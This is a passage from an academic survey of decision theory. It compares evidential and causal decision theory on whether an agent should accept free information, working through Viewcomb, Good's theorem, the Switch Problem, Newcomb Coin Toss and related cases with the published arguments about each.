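V(look) = 0.4 × $1,001,000 + 0.6 × $1,000 = $401,000.

So EDT tells her to take one box without looking, and she would pay up to $199,000 to avoid seeing the contents. (At 99% accuracy she would pay up to $979,000.)

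A causalist will find this worse than ordinary one-boxing. Suppose the agent pays the full $199,000 and then takes one box. She ends up with $801,000 if the box is full and loses $199,000 if it is empty. If she had looked and taken both boxes, she would have had $1,001,000 or $1,000. Either way, she gives up $200,000, whereas an ordinary one-boxer gives up only $1,000.

But that is still the dominance argument, with a larger sum at stake. An evidentialist who rejects it in Newcomb's problem has no more reason to accept it here.

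Nor does she have anything against the information itself. Suppose that she could look and then take one box regardless, and that the predictor forecasts this choice with the same 60% accuracy. The box would then be full with probability 0.6, so looking and one-boxing would be worth

0.6 × $1,000,000 + 0.4 × $0 = $600,000,

exactly as much as one-boxing unseen. The whole $199,000 comes from what she will do once she has looked. If her credence that she would stick to one box is t, then looking is worth t × $600,000 + (1 − t) × $401,000. This rises towards $600,000 as she comes to trust herself, but it never exceeds $600,000.

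It also matters that the predictor foresaw the offer. Suppose instead that the offer surprised him after he had made his forecast as usual, and that accepting it is no evidence of what he forecast. An agent whose credence in a full box is 0.6 can then look, take both boxes and expect 0.6 × $1,001,000 + 0.4 × $1,000 = $601,000. Under EDT, she should look, and she would pay up to $1,000 to do so. An evidentialist therefore avoids seeing the contents only if her willingness to look is evidence that the box is empty.

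### Which premise fails

Schwarz reworks Good's argument so that it applies to theories like EDT, and finds what the evidentialist would need for it to succeed. With e for an observation and A for an act,

V(no look) = max Σ P(e | no look & A) × V(A & e & no look),

V(look) = Σ P(e | look) × max V(A & e & look),

where both maxima are over the acts. The first line is again the maximum of some averages and the second is the average of some maxima. But the two lines contain different probabilities, and comparing them requires two conditions. The first is

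P(e | no look & A) = P(e | look), for every act A and observation e.

The second condition is that, given what is true, an act has the same chance of each outcome whether or not the agent has learned what is true. If both conditions hold, the agent can replace the probabilities in one line with those in the other, and Good's five steps are valid.

Viewcomb meets the second condition. For example, two-boxing with a full box pays $1,001,000 whether or not the agent knew the box was full. Viewcomb fails the first condition, because P(full | no look & one-box) is 0.6 and P(full | look) is 0.4. (For two-boxing both probabilities are 0.4, but the proof needs the condition to hold for the act she would choose without looking, which is one-boxing.) Looking lowers the probability of a full box by 0.2, which costs her $200,000 in expectation. It also lets her take the extra $1,000, so her net loss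 is $199,000.

Good's own formula weights each observation by the agent's unconditional credence P(e). Schwarz points out that if she is sure she will take one box and refuse to look, her credence in a full box is 0.6, and the formula assigns looking a value of $601,000. That value would be correct if her looking were no evidence about what is in the box, as with the surprise offer. In Viewcomb, she has that credence only because she is sure she won't look, so the formula overvalues looking.

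The theorem can't be saved just by choosing better states. Schwarz raises the possibility of going back to "the forecast is right" and "the forecast is wrong", whose probabilities don't depend on the agent's act before she looks in the box. Once she has seen a full box, however, they depend entirely on her act, because the forecast is right if she takes one box and wrong if she takes both.

None of this violates conservation of expected evidence. Conditional on looking, her credence that the box is full is 0.4. If she looks, her credence will go to 1 with probability 0.4, because she sees a full box, or to 0 with probability 0.6, because she sees an empty one. Her expected credence after looking is therefore 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.4, as conservation requires.

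Her credence falls to 0.4 earlier, when she decides to look. Before she decides, that possible fall is balanced by the possible rise if she decides not to look, as with the choice between one box and two. An agent who refuses to look is avoiding a decision that would itself lower her credence, and need not expect seeing the contents to lower it on average.

### Observations that depend on later acts

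Newcomb-style correlations don't always make information harmful. The states may depend evidentially on the agent's act while the observation doesn't. In Newcomb's problem, for example, she might have the chance to learn tomorrow's weather, which has nothing to do with the predictor's forecast or the prizes. Good's proof still works in such cases if we replace P(s) with P(s | A) and P(s | e) with P(s | A & e), because the weights P(e) don't depend on her act or on whether she looks.

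The proof fails if the probability of what she will see depends on what she will do after seeing it. This is awkward to model because her later act may also depend on what she sees. Let q be a list of probabilities for the possible observations and r a list of probabilities for her later acts, with two rules connecting q and r.

- Her policy assigns an act, or a lottery over acts, to each observation. Given q, it therefore determines r.
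- The world, including any predictor, determines how likely each observation is, given how likely she is to do each act. Given r, it therefore determines q. Call this rule f, and assume that it is continuous, so that a small change in r makes only a small change in q.

A policy makes sense only if some q is unchanged by applying both rules, first from observations to acts and then from acts back to observations. A fixed-point theorem guarantees that such a q exists. With two possible observations, q can be described by a single number between 0 and 1, and the two rules together map each such number to a number in the same range. The graph of this map begins on or above the diagonal and ends on or below it. Since the graph is continuous, it must meet the diagonal somewhere, and the number at that point is mapped to itself. Brouwer's theorem extends this result to any finite number of observations,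 and Tychonoff's extends it to infinitely many under suitable conditions.

For Viewcomb, let r be the probability that she takes one box and q the probability that the opaque box is full. Suppose the predictor responds only to r, so q = 0.6r + 0.4(1 − r) = 0.4 + 0.2r. If she always takes both boxes, r = 0 and q = 0.4. If she always takes one, r = 1 and q = 0.6. If she takes one box when the opaque box is full and both when it is empty, r = q. Then q = 0.4 + 0.2q, so q = 0.5, and this policy has an expected payoff of 0.5 × $1,000,000 + 0.5 × $1,000 = $500,500.

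The informed agent takes the best act given each observation, while the uninformed agent does a single act A whatever is true. Each agent's average uses the probabilities of the observations given that agent's policy. For each observation, the informed agent does at least as well, but the two averages weight the observations differently, so step 5 of Good's proof no longer follows. In Viewcomb, the informed agent gains $1,000 on each observation but is less likely to make the good observation.

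The fixed-point step is needed to show that policies which respond to the observation have consistent probabilities. It isn't needed to show that information can be harmful, because both policies in that comparison are constant, and a constant policy determines r whatever q is. Even for policies that respond to the observation, the probabilities aren't always unique. If the predictor never errs, q = r, and the policy of taking one box exactly when it is full is consistent with every q from 0 to 1. Something else would have to determine how often such an agent finds a full box.

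Economists know a version of this from game theory. Wheeler describes a game of Martin Osborne's in which neither of two players knows which of two equally likely states they are in, and each can expect a payoff of 2. If the second player learns the state, and the first player knows that she has, she will be tempted to exploit her knowledge. He therefore changes his move to protect himself, and she gets at most 1.5. She would do better if he could count on her to ignore what she had learned. Osborne thought that this could happen only in games, because a lone decision-maker can always ignore information. Like the first player, Newcomb's predictor has responded to what the agent would do with the information. But he has already moved, so only an evidentialist will treat his response as a reason not to look.

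### Causalists and free information

A causalist has no such reason to avoid looking in Viewcomb. If q is her current credence that the box is full, then looking and taking both boxes unseen are each worth $1,000,000 × q + $1,000, so she will not pay to look or to avoid looking. If CDT never recommended avoiding free information, EDT's recommendation to avoid it here would be a serious mark against EDT.

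But Maher (1990) showed that CDT can also recommend against free observations. This can happen when an act is evidence for a state that it doesn't cause, and the agent knows that this evidence will affect her later choices. She may then prefer not to use CDT for those choices. Maher adds that if she can control her future choices, CDT never recommends refusing a free observation.

Schwarz gives two simple cases. In Rain, the agent can take a black box or a white one, and before choosing she can look out of the window to see if it is raining. A reliable predictor has filled the boxes. If he expected her to look, he put $1 in the black box and nothing in the white. If he expected her not to look, he put $2 in the white box and nothing in the black. She is now 50% confident that he expected her to look.

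The values here use her present credences. If she doesn't look, she will take the white box, which is worth 0.5 × $2 = $1. If she looks, she will become confident that the predictor expected it and will take the black box, which is worth only 0.5 × $1 = $0.50. So according to CDT, she should not look. As in Viewcomb, the loss comes from what she will do afterwards. Looking and still taking the white box would be worth $1, which fits Maher's point about control.

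The refusal has an odd feature that EDT's lacks. When a causalist evaluates looking, she uses a credence of 0.5 that the predictor expected it, since looking can't affect his forecast. Yet she knows that if she looks, that credence will be close to 1 whatever the weather. So on the causal supposition that she looks, her expected later credence differs from the credence she uses now. This doesn't violate conservation of expected evidence, which is about conditional credences. Conditional on her looking, her credence that he expected it was close to 1 all along. But if foreseeable shifts in credence are suspicious, this is a better example than anything in Viewcomb.

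Schwarz's other case, Middle Knowledge, also has a black box and a white box. A psychologist has worked out which box the agent would take if she had no evidence in favour of either, and has put $1 in that one and nothing in the other. Somebody who saw where the money went hands her a note with the colour of the box with the money, and she is 90% confident that the note is true. If she doesn't read it, she is sure to get $1, because whichever box she takes is the one the psychologist expected. If she reads it, she will follow it and can expect $0.90. According to CDT, she should therefore leave it unread.

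Here Good's formula undervalues choosing now. If the boxes are equally likely to contain the dollar, each is worth $0.50 on the causal formula, and so is the best of them. But leaving the choice to her later whim is worth $1. Schwarz traces the failure to the assumption, harmless in EDT, that making a choice is worth the same as making it and taking the best option. Maher's condition fits even this case. If she had to settle on a colour today, she could expect only $0.50, so reading the note would be an improvement.

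An evidentialist refuses the information in both cases too. In Rain, with a predictor who is never wrong, not looking is worth $2 to her and looking is worth $1. In Middle Knowledge, not looking is worth $1 and looking is worth $0.90, as they are for the causalist. Rain also shows that control over her later choice won't always help an evidentialist. If she looks and still takes the white box, she can expect nothing, because looking is itself bad news.

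Skyrms argues that the theorem nonetheless holds for CDT. Each of his states K fixes everything outside the agent's influence that bears on the outcome, and an act can have several possible consequences in each state. He assumes that, given the act and the state, the observation changes neither how much the agent values a consequence nor the chance of that consequence. The observation therefore changes only her probabilities for the states. The expected utility of each act in each K is then fixed, as in Savage's theory, and Good's proof applies with P(K) and P(K | e) as the probabilities.

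Schwarz thinks this argument is too quick, and Rain supports him. The states in Rain are the two ways of filling the boxes. Whether it is raining affects neither the value of a dollar nor what is in either box, so the case meets both of Skyrms's conditions. The weather also gives the agent no evidence about the forecast, so P(K | rain) = P(K) = 0.5, and Good's formula implies that she will take the white box after looking. But she takes the black one, because she has learned both that it is raining and that she looked. The theorem needs the further premise that looking isn't evidence about K. With that premise, it covers a wide range of causal problems, including Viewcomb for an agent who will take both boxes whether or not she looks.

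Wells, a critic of EDT, concludes that a violation of Good's theorem doesn't by itself favour either side. He thinks the real problem for EDT is cases like the Switch Problem, where it allows an agent to gather free evidence that will change its recommendations in a way she can foresee.

### Making the act depend on the answer

Ahmed and Salow think "look before you leap" combines two pieces of advice, only one of which is obviously sound. They call that one Conditionality, the principle that a rational agent will make her act depend on the true answer to a question whenever she can freely do so.

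Suppose an agent is going to bet on heads or tails, and the question is whether it will rain tomorrow. She can bet on heads either way, on tails either way, on heads only if it rains, or on tails only if it rains. Under Conditionality, she should choose from these four options instead of the original two. The argument is that the larger menu contains the smaller one, since betting on heads either way is the same as betting on heads, and the best option on a menu can't be worse than the best option on part of it. This requires only that her preferences are orderly enough to rank the options on a scale.

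She might program a computer to detect what the coin is made of and place her bet accordingly, without learning the answer herself. Good's theorem follows from Conditionality and two more premises, which Ahmed and Salow call Questions and Equivalence. Questions is the claim that every observation gives the complete answer to some question that one could have specified beforehand. Equivalence is the claim that a rational agent who learns the answer and then chooses will do what she would have arranged by choosing from the larger menu.

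They use an unmarked clock to argue against Questions. Its hand points in one of 60 directions, and someone who glances at it can tell the direction only to within one place. If it points to 53, she learns that it points to 52, 53 or 54. Two of those are even, so her credence that the number is even rises to about 0.67, although it is odd. A bet that costs 60 cents and pays $1 if the number is even now looks good to her, but she will lose it. If the number is even, a losing bet on odd looks good to her in the same way, so she does better not to look. The possible observations overlap (52, 53 or 54 and 53, 54 or 55 could both be true), so they aren't rival answers to one question. The example relies on a disputed view about perception, on which she can learn something without knowing exactly what she has learned.

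Their example against Equivalence is the Allais paradox. Someone draws a number from 1 to 100. Many people prefer a gamble that pays $5 million on numbers 2 to 11 to one that pays $1 million on numbers 1 to 11. If both gambles also pay $1 million on numbers 12 to 100, many of the same people prefer the second, which now pays $1 million for certain. Suppose someone with these preferences can first learn whether the number is above 11. If it is 11 or lower, the two choices become identical, so her preference in at least one of them has to change. If it is above 11, the options in each choice pay the same. So in at least one of the choices, looking can lead her to take the gamble she now rejects, and it has no benefit that could make up for this. These preferences violate standard expected utility theory, and many philosophers take this as a reason to reject them.

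Neither example involves a predictor, and Conditionality has trouble with a case that does, Middle Knowledge. Suppose that the agent can set a machine to read the note and take a box for her, with its choice depending on the colour in any way she likes. By the causal formula, always taking black and always taking white are each worth $0.50, and following the note is worth $0.90. If she has the machine, she will set it to follow the note. But she would rather not have it, since choosing between the two boxes unaided is worth $1. The mathematics behind Conditionality is correct, and the best option on the larger menu is better than either option on the smaller one. But it doesn't follow that she is better off with the larger menu, because the psychologist has rewarded her for how she would choose from the smaller one.

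Viewcomb presents no such difficulty, provided that the predictor treats a machine's settings as he treats the agent's own choices. Suppose an evidentialist can use a machine that looks into the opaque box and takes one or two boxes according to her settings, without telling her what it saw. Setting it to take one box whatever it finds is worth $600,000. Taking both boxes regardless is worth $401,000, and taking one box only if it is full is worth $500,500 with the predictor described above. Taking both only if it is full is worth the same, since q = 0.4 + 0.2(1 − q) again gives q = 0.5, and 0.5 × $1,001,000 + 0.5 × $0 = $500,500. She therefore neither gains nor loses by using the machine. She would refuse it if the predictor emptied the box for anyone he expected to use a machine, but then she wouldn't consider it free.

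So Viewcomb, like the Allais case, is a counterexample to Equivalence, but its agent maximizes expected utility throughout. She would set the machine to take one box whatever it sees, and she would pay nothing to keep it from looking. But she would pay $199,000 to avoid looking into the box herself, because if she looks, she will take both boxes.

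## Foreseeable changes of mind

The agent who pays to keep the opaque box shut now prefers one-boxing, although she knows that looking inside would change her mind, whatever she saw. Some critics think this is irrational even if nobody offers her a look. They argue that if every possible observation would make her prefer two-boxing, she should prefer it now.

### A reflection principle for preferences

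Schwarz's *Preference Reflection* gives the general principle that if someone prefers A to B conditional on every possible answer to some question, she should prefer A to B before she knows the answer. He connects this principle with the ability to carry out one's own plans. Suppose an agent in Newcomb's problem registers her choice, learns what is in the opaque box, and can then change her choice for a small fee. The evidentialist would most like to register one-boxing and not change it, but she can't carry out this plan because once she knows the contents she will pay to switch.

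Arntzenius (2007), in *No Regrets*, proposes a numerical version called Desire Reflection, which says that how desirable something is to an agent now should equal her expectation of how desirable it will be to her later. He takes from Edith Piaf's song "Non, je ne regrette rien" the idea that a rational person shouldn't be able to foresee that she will regret her decisions. The principle allows for changes of taste. Someone who likes bananas today may know that she will like oranges better tomorrow, but she shouldn't now prefer a banana for tomorrow's lunch if she knows that tomorrow morning she will prefer an orange for that lunch. To argue against EDT, Arntzenius needs only the weaker demand that conditionalizing on new evidence should never by itself produce such a shift.

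Arntzenius gives two arguments against foreseeable changes of mind. First, a customer whose preferences shift foreseeably might pay 10 cents today to change a later order from juice to coffee, and another 10 cents tomorrow to change it back. Arntzenius admits that she could see this coming and refuse the first trade, but he still finds the shifts worrying. Second, he says that an agent should surely take the advice of a better-informed friend, like the one who would signal "take both" in Newcomb's problem. He argues that her later self is such a friend if she differs only in having learned more.

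His example is a small Newcomb's problem. Mary can take box A alone or boxes A and B. Box B holds $1, and box A holds $10 if a 90% accurate predictor expected her to take it alone, and nothing otherwise. The news value is $9 for taking A alone and $2 for taking both. If she then sees $10 in box A, taking both is worth $11 and taking A alone is worth $10. If she sees that box A is empty, taking both is worth $1 and taking A alone is worth nothing.

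Mary's credences can obey van Fraassen's reflection principle throughout. If she is 50% confident that box A is full, she expects her later credence to average 50%. But she expects her later value for taking A alone to average 0.5 × $10 = $5, and her later value for taking both to average 0.5 × $11 + 0.5 × $1 = $6. Neither equals the value she assigns now. Arntzenius attributes the discrepancy to the credences used to calculate news value, which are conditional on the act. Reflection constrains the expected later values of unconditional credences but not conditional ones. A causalist uses only unconditional credences in the possible states K, so her expected later values equal her current ones, provided that K and the act together fix the chance of each outcome.

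Schwarz's *Desire Reflection* discusses another way to extend reflection to desires, a conditional form on which the desirability of a proposition, given that its later desirability will be x, should be x. He shows that this follows from reflection for credences, and evidentialists can satisfy it. If box A is full, Mary will later value taking it alone at $10, and given that she will, taking it alone is worth $10 to her now. Her present values of $9 for taking A alone and $2 for taking both then follow from the identity for V, which gives a full box a weight of 0.9 if she takes A alone and 0.1 if she takes both. Arntzenius's equation goes beyond reflection for credences by requiring her to use the same weights for both acts, and evidentialists deny that she should.

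Schwarz agrees that the preference principle fails if "prefers" means "assigns a higher news value to". But he reads it as a principle about which act is more worth choosing, and he finds it highly plausible on that reading. He thinks its failure for news values shows only that news value isn't what makes an act worth choosing. An evidentialist therefore needs an independent reason to reject the principle if she wants to do more than repeat her theory.

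Arif Ahmed, who defends EDT, gives an example of a foreseeable change of mind. A soldier can spend her money on armour or on drink before tomorrow's battle. She values survival far more than drink, and armour would greatly improve her chance of surviving, so she should buy it. But suppose a time-traveller first tells her whether she will survive. Armour is then a waste of money if she is going to die and unnecessary if she is going to live. Ahmed concludes that she should buy the drink whatever she hears, although she should buy the armour if she hears nothing.

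Schwarz isn't persuaded, because if the soldier hears that she will die and chooses drink over armour, she should expect to die in an attack that armour would have let her survive, so her choice looks like a mistake. He expects people to divide over this case as they do over Newcomb's problem, and it probably won't convert anyone. A causalist could also restrict the principle to questions about things the agent can't influence, which would cover the contents of the opaque box but not the soldier's survival.

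Causalists can't claim to avoid regret in general. Arntzenius thinks CDT is unsatisfactory because of a case from Andy Egan. Johnny can press a button that kills all psychopaths. Pressing is worth 10 to him if he isn't a psychopath and −100 if he is. He is only 1% confident that he is a psychopath, but 90% confident given that he presses. On the causal formula, pressing is worth 0.01 × (−100) + 0.99 × 10 = 8.9, and not pressing is worth 0. But once he decides to press, his credence that he is a psychopath rises to 0.9, and pressing is worth 0.9 × (−100) + 0.1 × 10 = −89. (Arntzenius prints −80, apparently a slip.) Pruss (2025), in *An immediate regret principle*, likewise finds that a rule against decisions one would immediately regret supports two-boxing, but that some predictors leave the agent with regrets whatever she chooses.

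An evidentialist needn't accept that one-boxers regret their choice as soon as they make it. Arntzenius notes that if a one-boxer learns only what she is going to do, and her credences conditional on each act don't change, one-boxing still looks best to her. She regrets it when she sees what is in the boxes.

### The Yankees and the Red Sox

Arntzenius also describes a case where the change of mind seems to cost an evidentialist money. Mary must bet on every game in a long series of baseball games between the Yankees and the Red Sox. She knows that the Yankees win 90% of them.

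| | Yankees win | Red Sox win | News value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on the Yankees | $1 | −$2 | $0.70 |
| Bet on the Red Sox | −$1 | $2 | −$0.70 |

Without further information, EDT favours the Yankees. But before each bet, a predictor who is never wrong about Mary's choices or the games announces whether she will win that bet. If he says "you will win", a bet on the Yankees is certain to pay $1 and a bet on the Red Sox $2. If he says "you will lose", she will lose $2 on the Yankees or $1 on the Red Sox. Either way, betting on the Red Sox has the higher news value, so Mary always bets on them and loses an average of 70 cents per game. Someone who ignored the announcements and always bet on the Yankees would gain an average of 70 cents per game.

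Each bet's expected value, averaged over what she might hear, is the same as before. The probability of hearing "you will win" is 0.9 if she bets on the Yankees and 0.1 if she bets on the Red Sox. The Yankees bet is therefore worth 0.9 × $1 + 0.1 × (−$2) = $0.70, and the Red Sox bet is worth 0.1 × $2 + 0.9 × (−$1) = −$0.70.

Arntzenius intends the case as an answer to the evidentialist's question "why ain'cha rich?", because here evidentialists foreseeably end up poorer. Ahmed and Price (2011), in *Arntzenius on "Why ain'cha rich?"*, reply that he averages over the wrong population of acts. Wells accepts and explains this criticism in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, although he rejects EDT. EDT recommends betting on the Red Sox only after the announcement, when that bet has the better return, and not before it, when the bet has the worse expected return. Among people who have heard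 "you will win", those who back the Red Sox get $2 and those who back the Yankees get $1. Among people who have heard "you will lose", the Red Sox backers lose less. Arntzenius can make EDT look foreseeably worse only by combining the advice it gives after the announcement with the average return from before.

Ahmed and Price also argue that the example is subtly incoherent. They draw on Michael Dummett, who argued roughly that someone can't coherently believe she affects a past event if she can find out, before she acts, whether it happened. Suppose, for example, that Mary decides to bet on the Yankees if she hears "you will win" and on the Red Sox if she hears "you will lose". On a day when the Red Sox are going to win, either announcement would be false, so she can't follow this policy if the predictor is infallible and the Yankees sometimes lose. This problem doesn't arise if she always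 bets on the same team, as the evidentialist does, so the objection about averages seems more important.

The causalist's winnings depend on an assumption Arntzenius makes in a footnote, that she has no credences about which bet she will place. Wells works out what happens if she instead knows that she follows CDT. Let p be her credence that the Yankees will win, after she has heard "you will lose". The Yankees bet is worth 3p − 2 to her and the Red Sox bet is worth 2 − 3p, so she prefers the Yankees only if p is above 2/3. But if she is going to lose, the Yankees will win only if she bets on the Red Sox. So she can prefer the Yankees only while she is more than 2/3 confident that she will bet against them. She therefore can't foresee always backing the Yankees. Before the series, she would pay a small fee to silence the predictor, and so would an evidentialist.

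We still need a reason to compare only people who have heard the same announcement. According to Schwarz's *Why ain'cha rich?*, Ahmed in effect judges a decision rule by its expected payoff at the time of choice, computed from probabilities conditional on the act, and so assumes EDT. Causalists compare only people who are alike in everything outside their control, which assumes CDT. Schwarz is a causalist, but he has no neutral argument for the causalist comparison. He concludes that arguments from who ends up rich always beg the question.

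### The Switch Problem

Wells thinks the trouble with EDT is more serious when it permits an agent to look. He begins with a student who should study for a test but doesn't want to, and asks whether she could do something to make slacking off rational. She could drink a bottle of mouthwash, after which she should go to hospital instead of studying. But drinking it would be irrational, so it wouldn't help. She wants to make slacking off rational by a step that is itself rational and that she knows in advance will work. Wells calls this rationalization and suspects it is impossible.

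People are often nearly, but not completely, certain which way new evidence will move them. Suppose that one of 100 passengers is carrying a bomb, that 50 passengers are flying on each of two planes, and that a traveller can have one random passenger on plane A searched before she chooses a plane. She can be 99% confident that the search will find nothing, which would lower her credence that the bomb is on plane A from 0.5 to 49/99, or about 0.495, and give her a slight reason to board it. But there is a 1% chance that the search will find the bomb and give her an overwhelming reason to board plane B.

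The Switch Problem is a case of a foreseeable change of mind. Sue may take box A or box B, one of which contains $100 while the other is empty. Before she chooses, she may look at one of two switches, one red and one green. A predictor forecast which box she would take, then tossed two fair coins to determine where the money went and which switches were on. For each forecast, the four rows below are equally likely.

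| Forecast | Money in | Red switch | Green switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | on | on |
| A | A | off | on |
| A | B | off | on |
| A | B | off | off |
| B | B | on | on |
| B | B | on | off |
| B | A | on | off |
| B | A | off | off |

Whichever box she takes, the chance that it contains the money is 1/2, so each box has a news value of $50. Suppose for simplicity that the predictor is never wrong. If she sees that the red switch is on and takes A, only the first row is possible and she gets $100. If she takes B, three rows are possible, and B contains the money in two of them, so she can expect $66.67. If she sees that the red switch is off and takes A, three rows are possible, and A contains the money in one of them. If she takes B, only the last row is possible, and B is empty.

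| | Red on | Red off | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take A | $100 | $33.33 | 1/4 × $100 + 3/4 × $33.33 = $50 |
| Take B | $66.67 | $0 | 3/4 × $66.67 + 1/4 × $0 = $50 |

If she looks at the red switch, EDT requires her to take A whatever she sees. As in Newcomb's problem, the probabilities depend on her act. The red switch is on with probability 1/4 if she takes A and 3/4 if she takes B. If she looks at the green switch, EDT favours B by the same amounts. If the green switch is on, B is worth $100 and A is worth $66.67. If it is off, B is worth $33.33 and A is worth nothing.

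Before she looks, Sue knows she will take A if she looks at the red switch and B if she looks at the green one. So looking at either switch is also worth $50, and EDT permits all four of her options. She can choose which box rationality will require her to take by choosing which switch to look at.

Wells notes that in Viewcomb, EDT at least forbids the agent from looking, which would change its advice. In the Switch Problem, it permits her to look and gives her whichever advice she has picked. Wells concludes that EDT "commends an irrational policy of managing its own requirements". He adds this objection to Lewis's complaint about managing the news.

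He illustrates the oddity with a partner, Lu, who shares Sue's aims and decision theory but not her language. Sue looks at the red switch and Lu at the green one. Sue then insists on box A and Lu on box B, and they fight because they can't tell each other what they have learned. Both knew beforehand that they would fight and which box each would insist on, even though a fair coin determined where the money went and neither cared at the start which box they took.

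A causalist who is evenly divided about which box she will take doesn't have this problem, because each box is still worth $50 to her whatever she sees. If she instead starts out certain that she will take A, CDT requires her to take A when the red switch is on and B when it is off, but she can't tell in advance which she will see.

Wells considers the objection that this comparison is unfair, because an evidentialist expects to follow EDT after looking and a causalist expects to follow CDT. They have different credences and so, in a sense, face different problems. He replies by imagining a causalist who mistakenly believes that she will follow EDT. She expects the demands of rationality to change when she looks at a switch, but he says they won't, since both boxes will still be worth the same on the causal formula.

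That isn't quite right, because both boxes are worth the same to her only if she remains evenly divided about what she will do, and this causalist doesn't. When she looks at the red switch, she becomes sure that she will take A, and therefore that the predictor forecast A. CDT then requires A if the switch is on and B if it is off. So what CDT requires does change, but she can't know beforehand how, and Wells's conclusion still holds.

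He also concedes that he has no proof that rationalization is impossible. An evidentialist could accept rationalization in strange cases, and could also point out that it achieves little here. Suppose that Sue will take A whatever she sees, and that looking is evidence about the boxes only because it is a sign of taking A. By the identity for V, looking is then worth the same as taking A without looking, so EDT permits her to look only if A is already among her best options. If she liked B better at the start, say because it came with an extra $10, looking at the red switch would still lead her to take A, but EDT would forbid her to look, because looking would be worth $50 and taking B $60.

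This bears on whether there could be a case exactly like the student's, in which an agent rationalizes an act that began as the worse one. Wells leaves that question open. He can make both boxes impermissible at the start by offering one cent for looking at a switch, but they still start out equally good. Under the conditions just given, an evidentialist can't make a worse act rational by looking, unless someone pays her at least the difference to look. She can break a tie by looking, and although it is strange that she can foresee how the look will break it, she loses nothing by it.

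### Newcomb Coin Toss

Sue does lose something by looking if one of the tied options becomes more expensive. Suppose that box A costs $10 and B is still free. After looking at the red switch, she would still take A whatever she saw, since A would be worth either $90 against B's $66.67 or $23.33 against B's nothing. But before looking, A is worth only $40 and B is worth $50, so she would pay up to $10 not to look. Wells's other case, Newcomb Coin Toss, has the same structure with larger sums.

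A fair coin determines whether a box holds a cheque for $6,000 or an invoice for $4,000. The agent can take the box for free or buy it for $3,000. After the box is filled, a predictor forecasts which she will do and sets a light. He turns the light on if the box holds the cheque and he expects her to take the box for free. He turns it off if the box holds the invoice and he expects her to buy. Otherwise he tosses a coin to set the light. She can look at the light before she chooses, or pay $2,000 to choose without seeing it. If the predictor is never wrong, the news values are as follows.

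| | Light on | Light off | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy the box | $3,000 | −$3,667 | 1/4 × $3,000 + 3/4 × (−$3,667) = −$2,000 |
| Take it for free | $2,667 | −$4,000 | 3/4 × $2,667 + 1/4 × (−$4,000) = $1,000 |

Buying is better by about $333 whether the light is on or off, and remains better at 99% accuracy, although it is $3,000 worse overall. An evidentialist who knows herself expects to buy the box if she looks, so she pays the $2,000 to avoid looking, takes the box for free, and loses an average of $1,000 a round. A causalist looks at the light, takes the box for free whatever she sees, and gains an average of $1,000.

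Wells thinks that this succeeds where Arntzenius's case failed. In his view, riches are a sign of rational choice only if the agents had equal opportunities. He imagines an observer who puts a million in the opaque box only for people with blue eyes. If blue-eyed people tend to take one box, one-boxers will tend to be rich, but nobody would conclude that one-boxing was rational. He says the same about one-boxers in Newcomb's problem. In Newcomb Coin Toss, though, before the predictor does anything, a fair coin toss determines whether the box is filled, so nobody starts with an advantage, and the best explanation of why evidentialists end up poorer is that they choose badly. In *Riches and Rationality*, Gallow gives the causalist a different account of the link, on which the symptom of rational choice is long-run wealth creation, not long-run wealth.

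An evidentialist might answer that she would do just as well as a causalist if she could bind herself in advance to the plan she considers best, which is to look, or at least not to pay, and then take the box for free. Wells replies that the causalist can't bind herself either and still does better, so the lack of binding can't explain the difference. He grants that if every theory under consideration needed binding to avoid a bad result, the result wouldn't count against any one of them. But CDT avoids this result without binding. His reply seems right as far as it goes. The evidentialist needs to bind herself because she can foresee that she will disagree with herself later.

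Isaacs and Levinstein make a different objection, citing Ahmed. They point out that Wells compares agents with different credences about what they will do, so the agents don't face the same decision problem. The numbers support this for the first choice. On both theories, someone who expects to buy the box after looking at the light should pay the fee, because looking is worth −$2,000 and paying is worth −$1,000, while someone who expects to take the box for free should keep her money. The theories disagree only after she has seen the light.

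The evidentialist can then question whether opportunities are equal. Among people who see that the light is on, every buyer has the cheque, but only two thirds of those who take the box for free do. The buyers average $3,000 and the others $2,667. A causalist will say that these buyers were lucky in what they saw, and that each would have had $3,000 more by taking the box for free. So Wells's argument depends on comparing people before they look, and the evidentialist's defence on comparing them afterwards. The dispute about the Yankees was the same. Wells's case is still the stronger of the two, because his causalist can foresee her own choices and doesn't need to pay.

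### The red light

In all these cases, EDT's advice at one time conflicts with its advice at another, and if the evidentialist pays, she does so to prevent a later choice. Isaacs and Levinstein don't think this makes her an ostrich, because if she pays to avoid looking in the opaque box, she is protecting a plan she thinks is good. To vindicate Lewis's charge, they want a case in which she pays for good news and gets nothing else.

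In their case, John's captors have tossed a fair coin and will torture him if it landed tails. He first goes through two rounds in a cell, and in each he sees a light that matches the coin with probability 0.9 (green for heads and red for tails). Whenever he sees red, he can pay $1 to ensure that any later light is also red. His captors erase his memory between the rounds, and he is certain that he will make the same choice whenever he sees red. He now sees red and doesn't know which round it is.

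Paying can't affect the coin, and no later decision depends on it except whether to waste another dollar. But if John pays now, he has evidence that he also pays whenever else he sees red. So this might be the second round, and the light might be red only because he rigged it in the first. In that case, the red light would be weaker evidence about the coin. Paying therefore lowers his credence that he will be tortured, and if he minds torture enough, he should pay according to EDT.

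The size of the effect depends on how John should treat evidence about where he is in time, which is controversial. According to the Relevance Limiting Thesis, when he sees red he learns only that he sees red at least once. Whether or not he pays, the chance of that is 0.59 and the chance of tails together with at least one red light is 0.495, so paying doesn't change his credence. Isaacs and Levinstein avoid this problem with a technique from Michael Titelbaum. They add a second coin that decides which round has a bright light and which a dim one, so that no two of John's experiences are alike. If he sees a dim red light, his credence in torture is 0.9 if he doesn't pay and about 0.867 if he does. They also describe a version with twins instead of two rounds, for readers who think that memory loss is itself a failure of rationality.

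Suppose 2,000 prisoners pay and 2,000 don't, and the captors torture 1,000 in each group. Among those who don't pay, 1,000 see a dim red light, and 900 of these are tortured. Among those who pay, 1,090 see one, and 945 of these are tortured. The payers have bought 90 extra red lights, divided evenly between heads and tails, so a red light means a risk of about 87% for them, rather than 90%. Isaacs and Levinstein compare this to a migraine sufferer who pays a company that predicts her migraines to send her false alarms as well, so that each warning will worry her less. EDT wouldn't recommend that, because her risk is the same whether or not she buys the false alarms. After a warning, though, she would still be glad to learn that she had bought them, and John is paying now for evidence that he paid before.

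The conclusion depends on John having already updated his credences on the red light when he chooses. The dim light in each run can also be green, and the full set of probabilities is as follows:

| | Torture, given dim red | Torture, given dim green | Torture, before any light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays whenever he sees red | 0.867 | 0.060 | 0.5 |
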